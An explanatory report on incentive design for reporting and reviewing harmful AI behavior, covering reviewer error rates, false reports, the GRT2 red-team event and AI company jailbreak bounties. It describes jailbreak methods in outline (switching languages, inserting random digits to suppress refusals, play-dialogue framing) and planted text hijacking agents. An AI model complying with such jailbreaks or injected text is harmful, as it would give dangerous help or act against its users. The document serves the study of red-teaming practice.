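# Incentive Design for Reporting and Reviewing Harmful AI Behavior

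## How a reporting scheme works and how its results get distorted

A harm-reporting scheme lets people outside an AI company tell the company, or a third party, that one of its systems has behaved harmfully or can be made to. The reporter may be a security researcher, a hired tester or an ordinary user. A reviewer decides how serious the problem is and whether the report is valid, meaning that it meets the scheme's published definition of harm and its standard of evidence. The company or institute whose system was reported, called the developer, is then responsible for fixing the problems the reviewer confirmed. Only some schemes pay for valid reports. Most of these procedures come from software security, where companies have paid outsiders for reports of defects for well over a decade.

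People in the field use several basic terms loosely. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviors that allows the violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. It defines an incident as an event that has already caused harm, loss or a policy violation. A chatbot that users can talk into giving dangerous medical advice has a flaw, and if a patient follows the advice and falls ill, that is an incident. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) instead defines a flaw as unexpected behavior outside the model's intent and scope, as stated in the developer's own documents. Under that definition, a developer who promises very little would have very few flaws to pay for.

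Red teaming began in the military as an exercise in critical thinking. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that, for generative AI, it has narrowed to finding flaws in individual models. Researchers from CSET (2024), a policy center at Georgetown University, found that most people at the 2024 DEF CON hacking conference used "AI red-teaming" to mean testing a model by writing hostile prompts. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) defines a bug bounty as a program in which a firm offers outsiders rewards for discovering bugs in its systems, in order to improve security. Developers typically commission red teamers in advance, while bounty hunters take part without being commissioned and earn money only if they find something.

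### The life of a report

Suppose a pharmacist notices that a chatbot recommends dangerous doses of a common painkiller when the question is phrased as dialogue for a play. She spends several evenings varying the wording to see when it happens. Nobody owes her anything for that time. Wang and colleagues observe that in Google's bounty program, no contract covers a researcher's time, and whether effort leads to pay depends a lot on luck. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024) sets out the usual bounty rules, under which the company pays only the first person to file a valid report. If she spends more evenings gathering better evidence, somebody else might file first.

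A reporter who submits a finding gives up some control over it. Under the standard terms, the company pays only if she reports privately and lets it manage disclosure until it has a fix. In return she gets legal protection, recognition and perhaps money. The developer learns of the problem before the public does, but someone must read the report, which often lacks information they need. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they want to know the model, its version, how the reporter accessed it and the reporter's location. Of these details, most reporting forms collect only the model's name.

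The next step is triage, the first sorting of reports by validity, severity and urgency. Many software companies leave it to a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd. According to *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026), the company chooses the scope of the program and the size of the bounties, while the platform decides who may submit and on what terms. If the platform's rules deter a good researcher, the company bears the damage from the bug that nobody reported. In the procedure that Cattell and colleagues propose for AI, triage checks only whether the sample inputs and outputs support the claim. The pharmacist's report passes if her transcripts contain the dangerous dose.

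The reviewer then decides whether the behavior falls within the scheme's scope and breaks the developer's stated intent, and judges how severe it is. The reviewer may ask for more data first. Google publishes tables of maximum rewards, but its staff set the final sum, with bonuses and penalties for things like the quality of the report. The decision can also change the reporter's reputation score. *From Reviewers' Lens* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that on HackerOne, a report closed as "resolved" adds 7 points, while "informative", which means useful but needing no action, adds nothing. "Not applicable" subtracts 5 points and "spam" subtracts 10. A reporter whose report is wrongly rejected can therefore end up worse off than one who reported nothing.

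If the reviewer upholds the report, the developer pays the bounty and takes on the work of fixing the problem. If not, the pharmacist can appeal where the scheme allows it, though this takes more unpaid time. Cattell and colleagues want an independent panel to hear appeals, with access to the developer's confidential data but without passing it to the reporter. Without a body like this, she can accept the decision or go public, and if she goes public she may lose the program's protection as well as the bounty.

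The last stage is the fix. In *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a guide from CERT/CC, a long-established coordination center for software vulnerabilities, the developer prepares the remedy and the reporter confirms that it works before the people who run the affected systems install it. The remedy for software is ideally a patch, but fixing a model may mean retraining it, changing its architecture or narrowing the statement of what it is for, and the flaw can come back in the next version. The chatbot's users gain most from the repair, but they had no part in any of these steps.

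### Two kinds of error and the base rate

Two rates measure a reviewer's errors. The false rejection rate, *a*, is the share of valid reports that the reviewer rejects, and the false acceptance rate, *b*, is the share of invalid reports that the reviewer accepts. To work out what share of accepted reports are wrong, the developer also needs the base rate, which is the share of incoming reports that are valid.

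The following figures are illustrative. A scheme receives 1,000 reports, of which 50 are valid. The reviewer wrongly rejects 20% of valid reports (*a*) and wrongly accepts 2% of invalid ones (*b*). Each review costs $100, and the bounty (*B*) is $1,000. The reviewer therefore accepts 40 of the 50 valid reports and 19 of the 950 invalid ones. Although the reviewer correctly rejects 98% of invalid reports, 19 of the 59 accepted reports, or 32%, are invalid. The developer spends $100,000 on reviews and $59,000 on bounties and gets 40 valid reports, at $3,975 each.

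With *N* reports, *V* of them valid, and a cost *c* per review, the general formulas are:

- Share of acceptances that are wrong = *b*(*N* − *V*) / [(1 − *a*)*V* + *b*(*N* − *V*)]
- Cost per true finding = {*cN* + *B*[(1 − *a*)*V* + *b*(*N* − *V*)]} / [(1 − *a*)*V*]

A base rate of 5% is not far-fetched. Meta (2025) counted around 13,000 submissions to its bug bounty that year and almost 800 valid reports, which is about 6%. (Zheng and colleagues' collection of 9,942 HackerOne reports is 86% valid, but it holds only reports that were later made public, so it is a poor guide to what arrives in the queue.)

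If the number of reports grows to 10,000 but only the same 50 are valid, an equally accurate reviewer still accepts 40 valid reports but now also accepts 199 invalid ones, so 83% of acceptances are wrong. To get back to 32%, the reviewer would have to cut *b* from 2% to about 0.19%. Even then, reading the 10,000 reports would cost $1 million, and each true finding would cost over $26,000. Better judgment reduces the bounties paid in error, but reducing the reading bill requires fewer bad reports or cheaper reviews. The example probably understates the errors, since it assumes that a reviewer with ten times the work makes no more mistakes per report.

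### Four distortions

In the best case, reporters and reviewers make only honest errors, at fixed rates. But they also have their own interests, which affect different parts of the formulas. The table starts from the illustrative scheme and changes one figure at a time.

| Case | Valid accepted | Invalid accepted | Acceptances that are wrong | Total spending | Cost per true finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
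| 1,000 reports, *a* = 20%, *b* = 2% | 40 | 19 | 32% | $159,000 | $3,975 |
| Careless reports raise the total to 10,000 | 40 | 199 | 83% | $1,239,000 | $30,975 |
| Reviewer leans toward rejecting, *a* = 60% | 20 | 19 | 49% | $139,000 | $6,950 |
| Reviewer leans toward accepting, *b* = 6% | 40 | 57 | 59% | $197,000 | $4,925 |

**Careless reports** come from people who haven't checked whether their reports are correct. Some believe what they send, while others send low-effort reports in bulk in the hope that a few will earn a bounty, which the platforms call submission farming. In the example, an invalid report earns *b* × *B*, or $20, on average, so anyone who can produce one for less than $20 makes a profit on average. Language models have made that easy, and the open-source project curl ended its bounty in January 2026 after receiving a large number of AI-generated reports.

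**Coordinated false reports**, or brigading, come from people who want a particular outcome, such as the removal of an answer they dislike or an official finding that a model is politically biased. They may not care about the bounty. Cattell and colleagues worry that outsiders can't distinguish honest submissions from ones that look damning but rest on a skewed sample. A campaign can also succeed through volume alone. If 100 accounts send versions of the same false claim and reviewers judge each one separately with *b* = 2%, the chance that at least one gets through is about 87%. This figure assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are independent and that the campaign is no more persuasive than an ordinary bad report. The second assumption is optimistic, since these people are trying to deceive the reviewers.

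**Reviewers often gain from rejecting reports**, because in many programs they work for the company that pays the bounty, fixes the flaw and is embarrassed by it. Cattell and colleagues describe how an AI developer could reject a valid report by claiming that the system is operating within its normal error rate, a statistical claim that nobody outside can verify. In the table, the reviewer who rejects 60% of valid reports lowers total spending by $20,000. A manager who watches only the budget sees an improvement, but 30 real flaws stay open instead of 10. This distortion is also the hardest to notice from inside the company, since few people go back over rejected reports.

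**Some reviewers gain from accepting reports.** A reviewer might secretly split bounties with a reporter or earn a fee per confirmed finding, and an organization might want a long list of confirmed harms to show to funders or regulators. A milder form of this bias is favoring well-known reporters. Zheng and colleagues examined 259 pairs of nearly identical HackerOne reports that had received different outcomes. The reporter with the higher reputation got the better outcome in 60% of the pairs, and the one with the lower reputation did in 25%. In one pair, a reporter with 8,342 reputation points got a web-page defect accepted and fixed, while a reporter with 44 points had the same kind of defect closed as "informative". But the two reports concerned different companies' websites, and the second company's reviewer sensibly explained that the defect exposed no sensitive action. The study is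 decent evidence that leniency correlates with reputation, but it can't establish that the reviewers were wrong or that they benefited.

### Why AI behavior is harder to judge than a software bug

Although software reviewers sometimes disagree, they can usually run the reporter's demonstration and see whether the program breaks. Cattell and colleagues note that a model has no such clear line between an exploited and a non-exploited state, and that everyone expects it to make some mistakes.

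One difficulty is that the same input can produce different outputs. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested 876 harmful requests on four open models, using 20 combinations of random seed and temperature (a setting that controls how random the word choice is) for each request. Depending on the model, the responses to between 18% and 28% of the requests changed at least once between refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. Some of this variation came from the AI judge that labeled the answers, and the models were small, at 7 to 12 billion parameters, so the exact percentages may not apply to the leading systems, but reviewers of those systems face the same problem. If the chatbot gives the pharmacist's dangerous dose in one run out of five, a reviewer who tries the prompt once has an 80% chance of missing it, and one who tries ten times still has an 11% chance. A dishonest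 reporter can also exploit this randomness by running a prompt a thousand times and submitting the single bad answer.

Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as harm. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. Disagreement was greatest for prompts of middling to fairly high harm, which is where many contested reports would probably fall. People with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ratings, and more educated people gave lower ones. Such traits explained only about 2% of the variation singly and 7% in combination, so a scheme couldn't remove the disagreement just by balancing its panel of reviewers. The study deliberately used borderline prompts, and it tested requests rather than a model's answers. AI reviewers disagree too. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026)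 found that any two AI annotators gave conflicting safety labels to 10–20% of the samples in a standard dataset. This disagreement affects what *a* and *b* mean, because both rates presuppose a right answer, and a borderline output has one only if the scheme's published rules supply it.

Finally, the model may change between the report and the review. Providers update a model's weights, safety policies and serving systems without changing the address that customers use, as *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. Every hour for more than four months, they sent a tiny prompt to 189 live model endpoints and compared the probabilities returned for the first word fragment of the answer. They found 37 likely changes, on 29 of the endpoints. Their test detects new hardware as readily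 as new safety training, so many of these changes may have made no difference to harmful behavior. Still, if a reviewer can't reproduce the pharmacist's result, the pharmacist may have been wrong, the reviewer may have been unlucky, or the developer may have changed the model since. A developer who doesn't want to pay could even fix the flaw quietly and then reject the report as impossible to reproduce. Unless somebody had kept a copy of the old version, the pharmacist couldn't prove otherwise.

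## What counts as a valid report and how to prove it

A scheme that offers money for "harmful behavior" without defining it lets both sides cheat. Reporters can call almost any awkward answer harmful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found this problem even in academic research on jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give answers its developer trained it to refuse. An earlier study created 160 supposedly harmful requests and reported that jailbreaks for "political activities" succeeded over 80% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban on such uses. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten political requests against OpenAI's policy and judged that answering one would clearly violate it, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Other requests in the set asked for things like tips on using adult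 dating apps.

Developers can exploit the same vagueness. They can most easily dismiss a reported failure as part of the system's normal error rate when nobody has written that rate down. They can also reply that the reporter was misusing the system if its intended use isn't documented.

Publishing the reference before any reports arrive removes much of this freedom, but reviewers can still disagree about whether a response violates it. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) used three AI evaluators to check 5,000 responses against OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave, and their verdicts varied substantially. One response set out a home-school curriculum to suit certain religious views and left out evolution and climate change. OpenAI's o3 found no violation because the response introduced no falsehoods,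 but another evaluator found one. The spec required the model to be factual but didn't specify whether a deliberate omission violates that requirement.

More detailed rules produce more agreement, though not necessarily better answers. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) tested whether language models could tell which requirements an automated checker can verify, using the EU AI Act and the rules of FINRA, the US brokerage regulator. Rewording the instructions made no difference. Adding a decision procedure, rules for borderline cases and worked examples cut the share of contested cases by 31 percentage points for the AI Act and 20 for FINRA. But on the cases the new rules resolved, accuracy was 58% with one set of eight worked examples and 76% with another, equally correct set. Always giving the same answer would have scored 75%. The study tested models rather than human reviewers, but a scheme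 still has good reason to publish its worked examples with its rules and date each version, since a reviewer who could swap the examples after reading a report might change the verdict.

### Generative Red Team 2

The best-documented attempt to run a bounty against a written reference is Generative Red Team 2 (GRT2). AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists, ran it at the DEF CON conference in August 2024. AI Village's 2023 event had asked for single examples of a model behaving badly. When it announced GRT2, AI Village argued that a developer can dismiss any single example as statistically irrelevant, so a report should contain a representative set of prompts that shows a tendency to fail. Over two days, 495 participants prepared 200 reports and earned $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool.

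The target was OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with WildGuard, a second model that screens out harmful requests and answers. The standard for reports was OLMo's model card, the developer's description of the model's abilities and limits. *The Missing Section of LLM Model Cards* (McGregor, Anoke and Judd, 2024) points out that ordinary cards list benchmark scores without stating what the model is for, which leaves nothing for a reporter to contradict. The organizers therefore added a statement of intended uses. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the card's claims as intentionally lofty and unachievable. OLMo was supposed to support all common uses of a language model, while WildGuard blocked the harmful ones. Some claims were numerical, such as a refusal rate of at least 95% for toxic questions about members of minority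 groups.

Staff from the Allen Institute and the UL Research Institutes, which worked together on OLMo's safety program, acted as the company. Under the rule in AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants*, they paid a bounty whenever a report led them to change the model's documentation. Participants who disagreed with them could appeal to the organizers, who had independent experts to help settle disputes. AI Village's *Rubric* told the reviewers to grade each report on significance, consistency and evidence. For significance, they judged whether the report showed a violation of the model card. For consistency, they checked whether a published evaluation already covered the behavior, and overturning one required stronger proof. For evidence, they asked how the reporter had sampled and altered the prompts and how many they had run.

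AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* reports that the reviewers changed the terms after half a day. They raised the bounty for a report that changed the card tenfold, to $500, and added a $50 tier for a single prompt that produced a violation. They then judged all the earlier reports again under these terms and paid more than 20 bounties, mostly for jailbreaks. Because participants could mass-produce jailbreaks for $50 each, the reviewers then closed the lower tier to them, though a jailbreak could still earn $500 if it showed a general weakness. They reasoned that if a system behaves properly 99% of the time, anyone can find a failure in about 100 guesses. The restriction applied only to new reports, so nobody lost money they had already earned.

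McGregor and colleagues liken each judgment to a small peer review, and CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* (2024) describes the judges as working nonstop through the weekend. To manage the workload, the judges gave a report a full review only if it passed quicker checks first. Most reports went back to their submitters at the first check, usually because they demonstrated a known kind of failure rather than a systematic flaw. The judges also found that the event's setup was more permissive than they had expected. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, it sent the request back to OLMo with an added instruction to refuse, which did not guarantee a refusal. This made jailbreaks easier, and participants had no way to see it.

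### How two participants learned to prove a flaw

Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at CSET, began by jailbreaking OLMo, getting it to describe a bioterror attack by switching between languages. He earned a bounty after adding some statistics. (The organizers then restricted reports to English, because the reviewers had trouble grading Japanese and Korean.) He didn't understand the difference between a vulnerability and a flaw until he talked to an organizer and realized he should attack the model card rather than the model. The card did not rule out legal advice, so he asked OLMo to summarize laws he had made up. One was a Nevada "AI Sanitation Bill", and OLMo produced a summary with a bill number. He submitted eight such prompts with their success rates, then wrote 12 more when the reviewers asked for 20. The developers added a warning about professional advice to the card, and he won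 the prize for best single report.

Dustin Farley, who was fairly new to language models, needed longer. In AI Village's *Generative Red Team 2 Review*, he recalls having to ask the reviewers what a model card was. He had found that scattering random digits through a request often prevented a refusal. In their first written feedback, the reviewers told him to quote the claim he was contesting and compare its failure rate with the one he observed. After midnight he ran 20 prompts 25 times each, submitted the report at 3 a.m., and went through further rounds of revision before it earned $500. According to the new model card, such noise could cut the refusal rate for malicious requests from 90% to between 66% and 72%. He finished with two $500 bounties, seven $50 bounties and a $1,000 prize for the best body of work. Another of his reports failed because he ran out of time to count the results.

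Both men won prizes, so their accounts probably make the process sound more rewarding than it was for most of the 495. Even so, both needed personal coaching to produce acceptable evidence. McGregor and colleagues believe Farley would have given up without the early $50 payments. They recommend building a program around systematic violations of the card, with limited rewards for single examples. They also want a public list of successful reports and a tool that lets reporters label outputs by hand, and they call the tool the most powerful potential addition. Spot checks found several reports whose arguments did not match their data.

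The legal advice case also shows a weakness in using the developer's documentation as the standard. Other documentation, which the participants had not seen, already disclaimed legal advice, and the remedy was to add a disclaimer to the card. McGregor and colleagues call this denylisting, where the developer forbids uses as people discover they are unsafe. A developer can answer every valid report this way, and the model can then keep behaving the same way without violating the card. Under allowlisting, the developer lists the supported uses and treats all others as unsupported, which gives customers clearer information but leaves less to report. McGregor and colleagues favor a mixture, and add that a developer who can't judge reports about some use should consider prohibiting it. GRT2's card gave participants plenty to report because the organizers wanted it to be easy to attack, but a company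 that pays for reports against its own card has no such motive.

The reference can also be wrong from the start. AI Village's *Generative Red Team 3* says the organizers assumed the evaluations behind the GRT2 card were accurate, then found that faulty ones could give false assurance. For the 2025 event, they planned to pay people for finding errors in the evaluations themselves. Any scheme that judges reports against published failure rates probably needs a similar rule, since otherwise a developer could get valid reports rejected by using a badly designed test.

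### What a report has to contain

Participants in GRT2 could ask in person what was missing from their reports, but most reporters have only a form. For FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems, consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations and built their own form. The table shows seven of those systems and the new form.

| System | What it accepts | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports |
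|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | 4 | 7 | No |
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| Google's AI bounty program | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
| AI Incident Database | Hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents, any system | 7 | 19 | Yes |
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities, any system | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
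| MITRE ATLAS, a catalog of attacks on AI | Incidents, any system | 15 | 53 | No |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Security incidents, any system | 18–20 | 28–45 | No |
| FLARE-AI | All of these, any system | 6 | 17–30 | Yes |

Reporters wanted short forms, and security researchers warned that too many required fields would discourage reporting. The organizations that receive reports wanted more detail because they have to reproduce the problem and send it to the right team. The FLARE-AI form requires six fields and shows others depending on the answers to three opening questions: whether harm has already occurred, whether someone could exploit the flaw on purpose, and whether the report involves child sexual abuse material. If the report involves such material, the form stops and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, since even possessing the evidence may be a crime. Longpre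 and colleagues tested prototypes with security researchers but have not yet measured whether the form brings in more reports or speeds up triage.

A real flaw can fall outside a vendor's scope, or the reporter may have no way of knowing whether it counts. Google's bounty program covers three of the four categories of prompt attack that Google defines, and complaints about content go elsewhere. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) found 96 AI vendors with no disclosure channel and seven that explicitly refused AI reports. Another 49 used a bounty platform that had added a field for AI vulnerabilities, but their own policies did not address these.

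Only three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously. Anonymity protects reporters who fear retaliation, but it prevents reviewers from asking follow-up questions and makes it harder to pay reporters or hold deposits from them. FLARE-AI makes contact details optional and explains what they are useful for. A paid scheme could instead let reporters use a lasting pseudonym linked to a payment account.

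A claim about how often a model fails needs more than six fields. FLARE-AI has optional fields for session identifiers (which let the developer find its logs of the conversation), reproduction steps and statistical measures. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends recording the exact requests, the rule for selecting them, the version of any AI evaluator and how much the result varies across complete reruns. A scheme could follow GRT2's tiers by requiring little for a single example and all of this information for a larger award.

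### Four failures in fifty prompts

A report needs statistics only when the reference allows some failures. If the rules forbid an output altogether, one reproducible example proves a violation.

Suppose a model card states that the model answers 1% of medical questions harmfully, and a reporter shows 4 harmful answers to 50 questions. If the card is right and the questions are a fair sample, the number of failures *X* follows the binomial distribution, and the chance of four or more is:

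P(*X* ≥ 4) = 1 − Σ C(50, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(50 − *k*), summed over *k* = 0, 1, 2, 3

The chances of zero, one, two and three failures are 60.5%, 30.6%, 7.6% and 1.2%, which leaves about 0.16% for four or more. Either the card is wrong or the reporter got a result with about a 1-in-600 chance.

That inference holds only if the reporter fixed the 50 questions before seeing the answers. Suppose instead that the reporter tried 500, kept every failure and filled the remaining places with harmless answers. If the card is accurate, about five failures are expected in 500 questions, so the reporter will usually have the four needed. Nobody can tell the two cases apart from the 50 transcripts alone. Many honest reporters together create a similar problem, because those who find nothing unusual submit nothing.

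| How the four failures in fifty came about | Chance if the card's 1% is right |
|---|---|
| One reporter tests 50 questions fixed in advance | 0.16% |
| One reporter tests ten batches of 50 and submits the worst | 1.6% |
| At least one of 495 honest reporters, each testing 50, gets this result | 55% |
| One reporter tests 500 and picks the 50 afterwards | 74% |
| The reviewer draws 50 new questions after receiving the report | 0.16% |

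Repeating the same prompt has a similar effect. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that a prompt with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. They also gave Llama 2 7B Chat 160 requests from the earlier jailbreak study, without a jailbreak, repeating each up to 50 times at a high temperature. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in the original study had scored 88% on that model, though with a slightly different judge. A reporter who claims that a particular wording defeats a model should therefore state the number of tries and show that the wording beats repeating the plain request.

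GRT2 dealt with selective reporting by logging every prompt and answer on its platform, so participants could not hide failed attempts made there. But OLMo's weights are public, so a participant determined to cheat could have tested prompts on a private copy and then run only the successful ones at the event.

Having the reviewer draw new questions is more robust. The reporter has to describe the category precisely, for example as dosage questions phrased as dialogue for a play, and the reviewer then writes or samples new questions that fit. Because the reporter makes the claim before the questions are drawn, their earlier search doesn't bias the result. The sample does need to be large enough. If the true failure rate is 8% and the reviewer requires at least four failures in 50 questions, they would reject 43% of valid reports. Requiring at least eight failures in 200 questions means reading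 four times as many answers, but the reviewer would accept 99% of these reports, and an accurate card would fail the test only about 0.1% of the time.

Rerunning the reporter's own 50 questions takes less work but removes less of the bias. If every question has the same 1% chance of failing on each run, most of the hand-picked failures will disappear. If the card's 1% comes from one question in a hundred that fails every time, all four failures will return, and the reviewer will have learned nothing about the other 450 questions. Repeated runs of the same prompt also provide less information than the same number of runs on different prompts. Running *m* prompts *k* times each is equivalent to roughly *mk* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*] independent tests, where *ρ* is the share of the variation that comes from differences between prompts. Farley ran 20 prompts 25 times each and got 500 answers, but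 if *ρ* was 0.5, they were worth about 38 independent tests. Even so, a fall in refusals from 90% to around 70% would be unlikely to happen by chance.

The labels need checking too, especially if an AI evaluator decided which answers were harmful. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six widely used evaluators on two sets of human-labeled answers and found that the choice of evaluator was an important source of variation. When harmful answers are rare, wrongly flagged harmless answers can inflate the measured failure rate. If a model's true failure rate is 1%, an evaluator that catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 3% of harmless ones will measure 0.9 × 1% + 0.03 × 99%, or about 3.9%. A bigger sample would make this false finding look more certain. A reviewer can avoid most of the problem by having a person read the flagged answers, about 4 in every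 100.

### Severity scales and inflated claims

Reporters have a reason to exaggerate when a scheme pays more for serious flaws. Suppose, using GRT2's amounts, that a reporter presents a $50 finding as a $500 one, and that reviewers believe it with probability *q*. If reviewers downgrade the exaggerated claims they catch and pay $50 for them, the reporter expects 50 + 450*q* dollars, which is more than the $50 for an honest report whenever *q* is above zero. If they pay nothing for those claims, the reporter expects 500*q* dollars, which is more than $50 only when *q* is above 10%.

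The stricter rule would also punish honest mistakes, and people disagree widely about how harmful an output is. Some schemes go further and keep a deposit when the claimed severity is too high. Under a gentler arrangement, reporters supply the facts and the reviewer rates the severity, using the reporter's own rating only to decide what to read first. But a reviewer who works for the developer can save money by rating everything as minor, so the severity levels need to depend on facts that an outsider can check. GRT2's $500 tier did this fairly well, because anyone could look up whether the model card had changed. But it rewarded gaps in the documentation rather than harm, so a trivial omission could in principle have earned as much as a dangerous one.

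FLARE-AI's form records separately several things that a single score would combine. It asks for both individual and societal severity because academic researchers told Longpre and colleagues that flattery or subtle misinformation might look minor for each user but become severe across a population. It also records how common a flaw is separately from how severe it is, which makes it harder to present a rare failure as a constant danger. A scheme could also ask what access an attacker would need, as some existing forms do.

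A reporter cannot know enough to give some of these ratings. An outsider can measure how often a prompt causes a failure but usually does not know how many users send similar prompts. The developer can look this up in its logs, but if it is the only source of the number, it can understate it. It is reasonable to have the reporter prove the failure rate and the harm of a typical failure, and the developer disclose the usage figure to whoever hears an appeal.

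## What AI companies pay for and what higher rewards buy

In August 2024, Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in its chatbot's output. Anthropic already ran a small program for invited researchers, and that month it offered them up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many harmful questions. Such payments were still unusual in July 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, compared seven developers. DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu AI had no bounty of this kind, Meta paid only for privacy and security problems, and Google excluded jailbreaks. That month, OpenAI opened its first bounty for biological risks, the *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025).

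### The programs in 2026

The table lists the main terms. The terms for Google and for Anthropic's biology bounty come from *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum essay that also criticizes the programs.

| Program | What the company pays for | Payment | Entry and secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked or harmful agents, leaks of proprietary information, ways around account restrictions | From $250 | Public |
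| OpenAI Bio Bounty Program | A universal jailbreak that defeats a set biosafety challenge | Up to $50,000 | By application, with a non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic's biology bounty | A new jailbreak technique that gets answers to a set list of harmful biology questions | Up to $35,000 | By application or invitation, with a non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic's cyber jailbreak program | Jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 that help with cyberattacks | No amounts announced | Open to security researchers through HackerOne |
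| Google's AI bounty program | Harmful actions by AI products, data leaks, phishing, model theft | Up to $20,000 | Public |

In all five programs, the company's own staff decide whether a report counts.

OpenAI (2026) launched its Safety Bug Bounty in March with a focus on agents, AI systems that browse the web or operate other software for a user. The program pays for reports showing that text planted by an attacker can take over a user's agent and make it leak data or do something harmful. It excludes ordinary jailbreaks, such as getting a model to use rude language or repeat information anyone could find with a search engine. It may pay for other flaws case by case, if they lead directly to user harm and the reporter can identify a discrete fix.

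Under these terms, the pharmacist who found dangerous painkiller doses would probably earn nothing. Google excludes hallucinations and content that breaks its policies. Anthropic's public bounty for security flaws also excludes harmful content, but gives an email address for reporting it. Her best chance is OpenAI's case-by-case category, but an outsider can rarely say what change to a model would fix this kind of problem.

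The companies pay much more for conventional security flaws than for jailbreaks. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported in November that OpenAI would pay $172,000 for exceptional critical findings, more than three times its top prize for a universal jailbreak. OpenAI also planned a security sprint with outside researchers, as *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) reported. A more dangerous model does not automatically get its own bounty. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) set out the safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, the first model OpenAI rated as a critical cybersecurity risk. It mentioned external red-teaming, a round-the-clock response team and a jailbreak rating system under development with other companies, but it did not mention a bounty.

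At the time of the essay, OpenAI had rewarded only six reports through its Safety Bug Bounty, and the average payment over the previous three months was $250, the program's minimum. The essay suggests that OpenAI's systems are most likely already fairly robust, but also that too few people may know about the program or that OpenAI may interpret its rules narrowly to save money. The program's exclusions could also explain the low payouts, since most ordinary users would find problems with a model's answers rather than with its agents. Without a list of accepted and rejected reports, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

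The essay also objects, reasonably, to OpenAI's requirement that a hijacking attack work at least 50% of the time. If an attacker plants text on a page that 1,000 agents visit, a method that works 5% of the time will take over about 50 of them. The rule does make reports easier to check, because a reviewer who tries a 5% attack ten times has a 60% chance of seeing nothing. But it works badly near the threshold. A reviewer who demands five successes in ten tries would reject an attack that truly works 60% of the time about 17% of the time. OpenAI's detailed terms allow for less reliable attacks with a high impact if the reporter proves the result wasn't a fluke.

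### Prizes for a universal jailbreak

For the largest prizes, the companies use a fixed test to decide whether a jailbreak is "universal". In an early invited bounty, Anthropic gave participants ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms. A jailbreak counted only if the model answered all ten in detail. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months. A single $15,000 prize divided by those hours is $5 an hour or less, so the prize alone does little to explain why they took part.

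Anthropic opened a later version, with eight levels, to the public in 2025. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats. Four teams shared $55,000. One team passed every level with a universal jailbreak, another did so with what HackerOne called a borderline-universal one, and the other two needed several jailbreaks. In May 2025 Anthropic raised its top reward to $25,000 for attacks on an updated version of the same safeguards, and the top reward has since risen to $35,000.

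OpenAI has changed its test more often. The *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got answers to ten questions, and $10,000 to the first team to do so with several prompts. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the number of questions to five and replaced the $10,000 prize with "smaller awards" at OpenAI's discretion. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled the main reward to $50,000 and turned the bounty into an ongoing private program for GPT-5.6 and later models. It said it would tell researchers in the program about future changes in scope, so the public may not know which model the bounty covers.

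Companies also cite these bounties as evidence that their safeguards work. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* gives Anthropic's figures for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. Participants in a public bounty made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreaks, but they did find two jailbreaks that worked only for specific, simpler tasks. A private bounty drew 2,000 submissions and no jailbreaks.

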